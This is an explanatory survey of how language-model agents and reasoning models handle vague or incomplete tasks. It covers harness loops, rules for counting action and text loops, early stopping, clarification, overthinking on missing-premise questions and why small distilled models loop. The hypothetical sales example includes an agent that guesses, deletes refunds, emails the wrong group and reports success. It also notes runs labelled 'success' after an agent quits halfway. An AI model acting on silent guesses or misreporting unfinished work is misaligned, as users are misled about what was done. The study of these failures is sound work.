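# Vague tasks, looping and giving up in small and frontier language-model agents

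## Agents, vague tasks, and what counts as looping or giving up

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in repeated steps. The model calls a tool, such as a file search or an email program, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. People often give agents tasks that leave something out. The agent may then repeat itself, stop before the work is done, guess, or ask the user. People usually say that an agent "got stuck" when it repeats itself and "gave up" when it stops early. Researchers count these failures in different ways, and the counts also depend on how the agent runs.

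### The agent's cycle

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the tool calls, keeps the record of the run, and determines when the run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens, which software converts back into text. If the text contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. If it contains none, the text is a message to the user and the run ends.

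The transcript is the growing record of instructions, actions and results. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) writes the rule for updating it as Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), where Cₜ is everything the model reads at step t, aₜ is the action it writes, oₜ is the result that comes back, and ⊕ means "append". Almost every harness applies this rule literally, so a failed call stays in the transcript word for word, followed by its error message. If the transcript outgrows the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, *How the agent loop works*, warns that the summary may not preserve instructions from early in a conversation.

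To write each new token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten. The rule divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. For example, if only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the rule always picks the first token, which is greedy decoding. A greedy agent that reads exactly the same text twice will therefore write the same action twice. But the transcript normally grows at every step, so the text changes, and greedy decoding alone doesn't explain why agents repeat actions.

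*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists four ways a run of OpenDev, a coding agent, can end. The model can reply in text without calling a tool, or call a special tool to signal that it has finished. The run also ends if the harness uses up its recovery messages (at most three for each sequence of errors) or if the number of steps reaches a safety limit. Before ending a run, OpenDev checks the agent's task list for unfinished items.

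Anthropic's software sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer adds one. The documentation says that the loop "can run long on open-ended prompts" and gives "improve this codebase" as an example, but it includes no measurements. When a run ends, the software labels it as an error if it hit a limit and as a "success" if the model finished normally. Finishing normally only means that the model gave a reply with no tool calls, so a run in which the agent quits halfway and sends such a reply can also be labeled a "success".

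### Vague, ambiguous and hard tasks

A task is underspecified, or "vague" in everyday language, when its description lacks information needed to complete it as the user intends. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which builds a benchmark by removing information from complete tasks, distinguishes this from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer, while an underspecified request lacks critical information that anyone would need to obtain before fulfilling it.

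In practice the distinction is blurry. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "ambiguous" for both in *SHIELDA*, a review of what goes wrong in agent systems. In one example, a music student tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow". The student could mean the playback speed, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a segment, so the agent does not know the goal. In another, a user says "click this button" on a screen with several buttons, so the agent knows the goal but not which button to click.

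In an experiment, vagueness is easy to confuse with difficulty, because an agent that fails at a vague task might also have failed with full instructions. Pu and colleagues guard against this by starting with tasks on which agents show basic competence when given full instructions. For code repair, they kept only tasks that each of their reference models solved at least once in three attempts. This precaution matters most for weak models, which fail many tasks even with full instructions.

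This section compares the possible outcomes using a hypothetical example that no study has run. A user tells an agent, "Clean up the sales file and send it to the team." The agent can list folders, read and write files, send email, and ask the user questions. The sales folder holds two files, sales_q3.csv and sales_q3_final.csv. The address book holds two groups, regional sales and finance.

Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds, based on what made agents fail or diverge on office tasks. The sales request lacks information of all four kinds.

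| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example from Pu and colleagues | In the sales request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." | Whether to overwrite the file or produce a new one |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or methods to apply | "List top customers." | Which rows or values count as dirt |
| Input | Which file, source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." | Which of the two files |
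| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team." | Which group is "the team" |

The categories overlap a little. For example, a standard for clean data is a constraint if the agent uses it to decide which rows to delete, and part of the goal if the agent uses it to decide when to stop.

An agent can also sometimes find details that the request leaves out. Pu and colleagues score how easily an agent could recover a missing detail. The name of an input file gets a middling score because the agent can list the folder. The exact name the user wants for an output file gets the lowest score because the agent has no way to discover it.

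The sales request describes some details vaguely ("the sales file") instead of leaving them out. Pu and colleagues compared vague wording with deletion on one frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found vague wording particularly troublesome. It often led the model to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting a detail may make the gap easier to notice. Because the comparison used only one model, it doesn't show how model size affects the results.

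### Four runs of the sales request

In the first run, the agent loops. It lists the sales folder and sees two names. It reasons that the user must mean one of them, that the request does not specify which, and that it should check the folder. It lists the folder again and gets the same two names. It does this four times in a row.

In the second run, the agent opens sales_q3_final.csv, deletes three blank rows, saves the file, and replies that the file is clean. This counts as an early stop because the agent never sends anything.

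In the third run, the agent guesses. It picks the same file and deletes every row with a negative amount, assuming these are typing errors when they are actually refunds. It then emails the result to finance and reports success. Nothing in the harness's records marks this run as a failure, and the user may not discover the mistake for weeks.

In the fourth run, the agent lists the folder and the address book once and then asks: "I found sales_q3.csv and sales_q3_final.csv. Which should I clean, and should it go to regional sales or finance? Unless you object, I will save a copy and remove only blank and duplicate rows." This is a good question because the agent has already looked up what it could. It also proposes a default for the cleaning, where a mistake is easy to reverse, but asks who should get the email because a mistake there is hard to reverse. Pu and colleagues note that a question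 interrupts the user, delays the work and, if the agent asks too many, wears down trust. They say an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks.

### Counting loops

The first run contains two kinds of repetition. In a text loop, the model repeats the same words or argument in its reasoning. In an action loop, it repeats the same or an equivalent tool call without making progress.

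*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as a text loop if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. This measure catches the final stage of the failure but misses the beginning. In one of the paper's traces, a model with 1.5 billion parameters derived the same fact again and again before it collapsed into repeating a single statement. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models repeat an argument before they repeat the words. A count of repeated sequences therefore probably understates how often models go in circles. Both studies used mathematical or logical problems, not requests with missing details, so their results are evidence about the models rather than about the effects of vagueness.

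Rules for counting action loops differ a good deal, although these loops look easier to count because a program can compare two tool calls exactly. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a loop when an agent repeats any earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same tool and arguments for three or more turns in a row. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, a widely used harness, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that inserts a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures.

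The sales agent listed its folder four times. The first rule counts this as looping at the second call, the next rule at the third, and the OpenHands rule at the fourth. The last harness would not have responded by then. Loop rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same rule.

The rules also differ on waiting. An agent that checks every minute whether a download has finished makes identical calls for a good reason. Chen and colleagues exclude such calls once the result changes, but a rule based only on the tool and its arguments counts them as looping. Any rule that requires an exact match misses an agent that repeats a search with one irrelevant word changed each time.

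To catch those cases, some researchers have another language model judge the transcript. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses a judge that looks for an agent repeating an attempt with "semantically identical actions" while nothing material has changed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check whether each group of consecutive steps repeats the previous group without progress.

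Judges also make mistakes. Bi and colleagues inserted known failures into successful runs and asked GPT-5.1 to identify the type of each failure from the full transcript. It was right 18 percent of the time. Their method, which first breaks the transcript into structured steps, raised this to 46 percent. The judge in *Blind Spots* has an easier task, a separate yes-or-no decision for each type of failure, so these figures do not apply to it directly. They are still a reason to trust large differences between judged rates more than small ones.

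Some endless loops are caused by the code around the model rather than by the model itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could repeat forever. All 68 failures it analyses occurred because the program sent work back to a model, a tool or another agent with no firm limit on the number of repeats. In one case, the code kept requesting a plan until the model produced one that the program could read. If the model never did, the requests would continue and the bill would grow indefinitely. A retry limit would have ended the run.

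### Stopping too late and stopping too soon

Some agents keep acting after they have produced their final answer, which Bi and colleagues call a termination miss. Suvarna and colleagues include agents that continue after the task is clearly hopeless.

*RADAgent* (2026) uses open models to automate the analysis of DNA sequencing data. Its model did not recognise that a task was complete and repeated a tool call instead. The harness responded with a message that forced a summary. It sent 14 such messages over six sessions, and 12 of them ended the loop. In a transcript, this failure looks just like an action loop unless the observer knows that the work was already finished.

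Giving up can turn into a loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* quotes an agent that announced at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system did not respond. The agent called a tool named "give_up", then repeated the announcement and the call.

Early stopping means that an agent ends a run with the work unfinished, on a task it could have completed. An agent that the harness cuts off at a step limit has not given up, although its work is also unfinished. The harness's run labels are usually enough to distinguish the two cases.

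Bi and colleagues detect early stopping proper by extracting the end conditions from the instructions and asking a model whether the final output meets them. Suvarna and colleagues use a judge to look for agents that declare a task complete before meeting its explicit objectives. Either method should catch the second sales run, because "send it" is an explicit objective and the agent sent nothing. But they couldn't determine whether deleting three blank rows was enough cleaning, because the user never set a standard. Vague tasks therefore make early stopping harder to measure, whether or not they make it more common.

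An agent may also end a run by asking the user for missing information (clarification) or by declining to act because the task cannot or should not go ahead as given (abstention). Both resemble early stopping but are often the right thing to do. If the sales folder were empty and the user unreachable, the agent would be right to say so and stop. The harness may be unable to distinguish among early stopping, clarification and abstention. Bolin notes that the message ending a run may be an answer to the request or a follow-up question. Anthropic's software has a separate tool for asking the user questions, but one of its permission settings, meant for unattended agents, blocks that tool, so an agent under that setting can ask only in its closing message.

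An agent's question is justified if the information it asks for is really missing, and needless otherwise. When an agent claims that it lacks information, Bi and colleagues check the transcript. If the information is absent, they accept the claim and attribute the fault to the input; if it is present, they conclude that the agent overlooked it. They separately flag agents that act on an ambiguous request without asking, as the third sales agent did. The transcript check is a little too lenient, though. A sales agent that asks "which file?" before listing the folder would pass, because the file names are not yet in its transcript, even though one tool call would have put them there.

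### Two claims to test

The first claim is that vague tasks cause small agents to loop or stop early. Small agents are built on models that can run on a consumer device, which in 2026 means roughly fewer than 10 billion parameters by Suvarna and colleagues' definition. The second claim is that frontier models, the most capable ones available, fail in the same way.

A direct test of the first claim would take tasks that a small model can complete, remove information from some of them, and count loops and early stops by one fixed rule. The second claim needs the same test with a frontier model. Most studies vary the wording of the task or the size of the model, but not both. Combining a finding about vague tasks in large models with a finding about loops in small ones is therefore an inference that could be wrong. A small agent that loops on vague tasks may loop just as often on fully specified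 tasks of the same difficulty, in which case the missing information is not the cause.

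## How missing information prolongs a model's reasoning

A researcher can isolate the effect of missing information by asking a model the same question twice, once complete and once with a needed fact removed. Several groups have done this with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They mostly used mathematics problems, and few set out to compare small models with large ones.

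Overthinking, which means reasoning for longer than a question needs, also happens when the question is complete. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning after they had first reached the answer they eventually gave. Overthinking can be attributed to missing information only if it exceeds the amount found on complete questions.

### The missing-premise study

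*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a logical definition of a missing premise. Let P be a set of premises, Q a question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow from P. A complete question has exactly one such answer, so |F(P, Q)| = 1. If removing one premise from P leaves a set P′ for which |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1, the question has a missing premise, because the remaining premises no longer determine a single answer.

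The researchers built four sets of questions. For the first, they deleted one number from each of 582 grade-school word problems in a collection called GSM8K and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. For the second, they removed a premise from each of 58 competition problems in the same way. The third has 300 questions that pair the story from one simple problem with the question from another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. The fourth has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Only the first two sets have matching versions with nothing missing, so only they let us compare response lengths directly.

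Length here means the average number of tokens in the reasoning and answer combined. A model abstained if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact. GPT-4o judged this from the last two paragraphs of each response. The GSM8K results are below.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Tokens, fact missing | Tokens, complete | Ratio | Abstained when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
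| Gemini 1.5 | No | 103 | 156 | 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 131 | 148 | 0.9 | 53.8% |
| Phi-3 medium | No | 210 | 216 | 1.0 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 202 | 212 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 219 | 246 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Yes | 838 | 348 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 762 | 449 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 2,302 | 519 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 1,516 | 384 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
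| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 3,246 | 1,226 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Yes | 5,024 | 1,896 | 2.6 | 16.0% |

Fan and colleagues summarise this as two to four times as many tokens, which is roughly right for GSM8K. The ratios were lower on the competition problems, from 1.1 for o1-mini to 3.0 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A seventh reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote 4,780 tokens on GSM8K questions with missing information and 1,896 on complete ones. However, the paper gives identical complete-question lengths for QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B on both sets. This looks like a copying error, so the ratio for one of the two models is probably wrong.

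The non-reasoning models wrote slightly less when a fact was missing, and most of them abstained more often. But o1, a reasoning model, abstained more than any other model in the table. On the undefined formulas, o1 and o3-mini abstained in 78 and 76 percent of cases, more often than four of the five non-reasoning models. A model trained to reason can evidently still abstain when information is missing. All the open models in the study have at least 10 billion parameters, so its main results are not about small models.

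### From noticing the gap to an invented answer

An abstention rate measures how often a model declines to answer, not how often it detects that information is missing. To measure detection, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning paragraph by paragraph for the first doubt about whether the question was solvable. On GSM8K, 95.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained such a doubt. It first appeared, on average, in the second paragraph, and about fifty more paragraphs followed.

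In one question, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find the original price. Early on, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "the problem doesn't give any specific information about a discount". Two paragraphs later it wrote "Wait, perhaps the problem is incomplete?" and then "But maybe I need to make an assumption here." It reread the question. It suggested that the user had left out an earlier part of the exercise, that this was a trick question, or that the price included sales tax, and raised an objection to each. Near the end it wrote "This is really confusing" and settled on $26, assuming a 25 percent discount. GPT-4o replied to the same question in a few sentences, with a request for the discount.

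(The original GSM8K question does give a 25 percent discount. DeepSeek-R1 may have been recalling the benchmark rather than guessing.)

Word counts suggest that this trace is typical. In DeepSeek-R1's responses, "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" together appeared about 4 times when the question was complete and 45 times when a fact was missing. The number of paragraphs grew much less, from 21 to 54, so the extra text contained more guessing per paragraph than usual. Long responses from s1.1-32B also became somewhat more repetitive when a fact was missing. The average similarity between their paragraphs rose from 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

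The claim that models nearly always notice missing information is less secure. The judge counted any paragraph that doubted whether the question gave enough information. A cautious model might express the same doubt about a complete question, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found much lower rates of recognition on a mixture of mathematics, history, science and medical questions. Two open models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, recognised that information was missing in 45 and 53 percent of cases and abstained in 19 and 21 percent, so they abstained in only about two-fifths of the cases where they recognised the problem.

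### Why the reasoning has no natural end

When a premise is missing, as in Kyle's question, a model can't rule out a guess by checking it. If the discount is d, the original price is 19.50 / (1 − d), so a discount of 25 percent gives $26 and a discount of 40 percent gives $32.50. Models often check an answer by working backwards, but both of these pass, because 26 × 0.75 and 32.50 × 0.60 both equal 19.50, and the same is true for any other discount the model guesses.

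If the question included the discount, the same check would rule out every price but one, and a calculated price that passed it would give the model a good reason to stop. Without the discount, the check cannot favour one guess over another, and rereading the question adds no information. The text supports only the conclusion that nobody can determine the price. A model that does not accept this as an answer has no more reason to stop at its fifth guess than at its first.

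This argument follows from the definition of a missing premise, but none of these studies tested it directly. It also can't be the whole explanation, because some models do stop when no answer is in reach. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives an example from well-posed but very hard mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts used about 102,000 tokens at the easiest level and 74,000 at the hardest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,000 to 20,000.

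*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers deleted the question from legal multiple-choice items and left only the options. A Claude Sonnet model with extended thinking wrote 59 tokens, although it could have used 2,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,363. Models normally have a reason to stop reasoning when they reach an answer, and they differ in whether they have learned to stop when they can't reach one.

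### What training rewards

Fan and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning to how models are trained. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, having the model attempt many problems and rewarding responses that are correct and properly formatted. Some also reward longer reasoning. If extra length carries little penalty and sometimes leads to the right answer, the model learns to keep trying. Other models then acquire this tendency through distillation, which is training on the responses of an existing model.

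To test the second step, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to undefined formulas. The trained model wrote longer responses than before to GSM8K questions, whether they were complete or missing a fact, and abstained less often. It wrote more when a fact was missing than when the question was complete. A small model can evidently acquire the habit from very few examples. But all 50 examples showed overthinking about unanswerable questions, so the model was copying the behavior it was trained on, and the test can't show how DeepSeek-R1 came to behave this way.

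The contrast with non-reasoning models fits the training explanation, and it also appears in *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026). *DNR Bench* tested 2025 models on 150 trick prompts, and on some of them models used up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary. On the 50 unanswerable prompts, GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, was right 42 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 with thinking 12 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 never. However, the scores count only what a model produced within 1,000 tokens, which penalises long reasoning by design.

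GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 come from different companies, so comparing them also mixes the effect of reasoning training with the effects of their other differences. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models, in six families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions' responses showed no detectable difference in length between answerable and unanswerable questions. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was credibly larger than in the ordinary versions.

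The most direct evidence comes from a training experiment by Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They continued training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on answerable problems only. They then scored the models' responses to questions with missing premises, giving credit for asking for the missing information, abstaining, or answering with a formula that leaves the unknown as a variable. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, while their accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 37 to 65 percent and from 43 to 69 percent, respectively.

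Rewarding only correct answers makes these models worse at handling missing information, at both sizes. Tong and colleagues scored what the models did but didn't measure how long they reasoned. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that training pushes models to commit to an answer, but it doesn't show whether training also causes the longer reasoning.

### Repeated checking as self-doubt

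*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reasoning that repeatedly verifies something already correct, which it calls "self-doubt". The term describes a pattern in the text and does not imply that the model feels anything.

A second model sorted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses to three sets of complete mathematics questions into three groups: overthinking with self-doubt, overthinking without it, and no overthinking. More than 80 percent of the responses in every set counted as overthinking. Self-doubt appeared in 62 percent of responses to competition problems, but in only 5.9 percent on GSM8K and 13.5 percent on a set of very easy questions. The paper calls self-doubt a major contributor to overthinking, but its figures support that only for the competition problems.

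Peng and colleagues suggest that models defer too much to the user and so hesitate to challenge the question. They wrote a prompt telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, to report anything missing, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. On the GSM8K questions with missing premises, Qwen3-32B's responses shrank from 2,957 tokens to 530, and its abstention rate rose from 43 to 82 percent. This shows that the model could already recognise many of the gaps. But because the prompt combined the check for missing information with a request for brevity, the experiment can't separate their effects. The prompt also didn't always reduce self-doubt, which fell to 38 percent on the competition problems but rose to 17 percent on complete GSM8K questions.

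Some evidence suggests that expressions of doubt prolong reasoning rather than merely accompany it. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), researchers made a 1.5-billion-parameter model less likely to write hesitation words. Its reasoning became about 9 percent shorter and its accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, while penalising random words had little effect. However, a model that keeps checking its work may not have reached a correct answer. In 960 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more recalculation and self-contradiction in wrong responses than in right ones of similar length.

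All of these measurements of self-doubt come from complete questions. Applying the idea to questions with missing premises is an extrapolation, because such questions have no correct answer for the model to keep verifying. On the question about Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 instead kept reconsidering its correct judgement that the question was incomplete.

### Whether the effect persists in 2026

The 2025 contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models is now largely a difference in settings. According to *Exstill* (2026), every frontier model reasons, and small models such as Qwen3.5-4B and LFM3-1.7B reason unless the user turns reasoning off.

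The extra length persists in newer tests of open models, but it is smaller. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a ratio of 1.2. The missing information came up within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning. Across all their reasoning models, they estimated an 85 percent probability that unanswerable questions lead to longer reasoning, which is fairly weak support. Their 83 human participants spent about the same time on both kinds of question. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the ratio was 1.5 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 30-billion-parameter one.

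Differences in method probably explain part of the drop. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned their models that information might be missing and told them to stop early if it was. Fan and colleagues gave no warning and used greedy decoding for the open models, which can make a model repeat itself word for word and so inflate its average output length. Greedy decoding can't account for the whole effect, since o1 and o3-mini ran on their makers' default settings and still wrote 2.4 and 3.9 times as much. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because results vary even for the same model. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same GSM8K questions, both with greedy decoding, Fan and colleagues recorded 2,302 tokens and Peng and colleagues recorded 1,249.

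The best evidence on small models comes from *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), which varied both the completeness of the question and the size of the model. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters used about 4,400, 4,500 and 4,600 tokens, respectively, on unanswerable questions. They handled 47 to 54 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 85 to 92 percent of answerable ones. Within this size range, smaller models were not noticeably worse at handling missing information, and the smallest did slightly better than the other two. Even when the 4-billion-parameter model explicitly identified a missing premise, it invented an answer more than 40 percent of the time. The main results don't give token counts for answerable questions, so they don't show how much of the reasoning was due to the missing information.

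Nobody appears to have repeated the length comparison on the frontier models of late 2026. A test of early-2026 models published by Arena, a model-comparison site, comes closest. It put 100 nonsense questions, written in real technical vocabulary, to more than 80 models at various reasoning settings. Models clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the most, GPT-5.4 rejected 48 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 37 percent. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made detection worse. The test measured rejection rather than reasoning length, and a nonsense question differs somewhat from one with a missing fact. Still, it suggests that by early 2026 some frontier developers had largely fixed their models' failure to challenge bad questions and others had not.

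### From single questions to agents

These experiments all gave the model a single question and no tools, so we can only infer that their results apply to agents. An agent might stop guessing if it can look up the missing detail, as the sales agent from the previous section could do with the file names. But that agent can't look up which rows the user considers dirty, which leaves it in much the same position as DeepSeek-R1 with Kyle's book.

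Long reasoning also leaves an agent less time and fewer tokens for acting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on agents that keep reasoning when they should be interacting with their surroundings, though that research concerns overthinking in general rather than missing information.

Most of the reasoning models in the missing-premise study repeated themselves for a while and then gave a definite answer based on an assumption. If this pattern carries over to agents, the sales agent would deliberate at length about the two files, pick one, and email it to somebody, rather than repeat one tool call forever.

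## Why small reasoning models repeat the same text

Most models in the missing-premise study eventually stopped and gave an answer. Small reasoning models sometimes never answer because their reasoning turns into a text loop that continues until the response reaches its token limit. The main study of this failure, by Pipis and colleagues, compared models with different sizes and training on competition problems with no missing premises.

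### How often small models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for US high-school students. They collected 20 responses for each combination of problem, model and temperature, using six temperatures from 0 to 1 and a limit of about 30,000 tokens. A loop again means a 30-token sequence that appears at least 20 times.

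Taking 20 responses at temperature 0 can be useful because greedy decoding often produces different text across runs, although in theory it shouldn't. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the differences come from tiny rounding errors, which vary with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. These errors can reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens, and the responses differ from that token on.

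The table gives loop rates at temperature 0 for six models trained by distillation and for QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose responses two of the six were trained on.

| Model | Teacher | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
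| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |

Within each family, smaller models loop more. Training matters too, since one of the two 7B students loops five times as much as the other. Reasoning models also loop more than non-reasoning models from the same families, some of which barely loop.

The absolute rates depend on the counting rule. If a sequence of 10 tokens appearing 10 times counted as looping, QwQ-32B's rate would be 49 percent instead of 4 percent. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this looser rule flagged and found that nearly all the repetition was harmless, such as a calculation that kept reusing one expression. Smaller models looped more under both rules.

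The models generally looped more on hard problems. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared looping on the 20 easiest and 20 hardest at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13 percent of its responses to the easy problems and 51 percent of those to the hard ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

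Pipis and colleagues conjecture that every model, however large, may loop on some hard enough problem. A similar count on the very hard mathematics in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* found loops in 1.0 percent of responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.9 percent from GLM 5.1 and none from Kimi K2.6, all large open models.

The best clue to the cause is that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops about seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, so OpenThinker3-1.5B's probabilities must differ from QwQ-32B's. Pipis and colleagues call these differences errors in learning and describe two ways they cause loops.

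### When the model can't identify the right step

OpenThinker3-1.5B, the model mentioned earlier that derived one fact again and again, was working on a problem about pairing letters into words. The researchers cut its response just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

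A short calculation shows how a student can end up like this even if its teacher usually takes the right step. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations, each with its own right next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁, …, qₙ for the *n* right steps. Training minimises the average loss

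ℓ = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)(log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) must all equal the same constant. Because the probabilities add up to 1, that constant is 1. Therefore

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

The student gives the easy step the same probability as the teacher does, *p*, but divides the remaining 1 − *p* equally among *n* candidates, including the right step. If *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the teacher gives the right step a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding picks it. The student gives the right step only 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the easy step 0.30, so greedy decoding picks the easy step. If that step leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding picks it again.

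The easy step wins whenever the number of candidates, n, is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here, so three candidates are enough.

The derivation assumes that the student can't distinguish the situations at all. A real model usually can to some extent, and its input also includes its own earlier text, which might help it detect that it is repeating itself. Pipis and colleagues therefore tested the idea on an artificial task.

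### The star-graph experiment

The task uses a star graph, a network in which several arms extend from a central point called the root. The main version has five arms, each four steps long, with the goal at the end of one. A separate starting point leads to the root. The model receives a list of all the connections, with randomly assigned labels, and must write out a walk from the start to the goal.

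Every point outside the root has only one way forward, so the model can copy the next step from the list. At the root it has to choose among five arms, and only one leads to the goal. Standard training usually fails to teach this choice.

The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, from scratch on 2 million example walks. Each step in these walks went toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The choice at the root therefore matches the worked example, with p = 0.3 and n = 5.

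With greedy decoding, the trained model often moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, while picking an arm at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. With arms two steps long, the same network learned the choice at the root and solved nearly every graph without looping. In these tests, the model looped only when the choice was hard to learn.

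A follow-up varied the size of the network on the two-step graphs, with more possible labels to make the task harder. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never jumped back from the root. A 2-layer network with 14 million parameters jumped back about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer network with 7 million parameters about 53 times. This is the clearest evidence that small size can itself cause loops, because the networks learned from the same kind of data. But these networks are far smaller than any model in the table above, and the task is far simpler than a mathematics problem.

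### When the model repeats its own mistake

OpenThinker3-1.5B failed differently on another problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Its reasoning moved forward but kept reaching the same contradiction. The model derived a correct condition, misapplied it, and concluded that the last digit had to be zero, which the problem rules out. It noticed the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake five more times.

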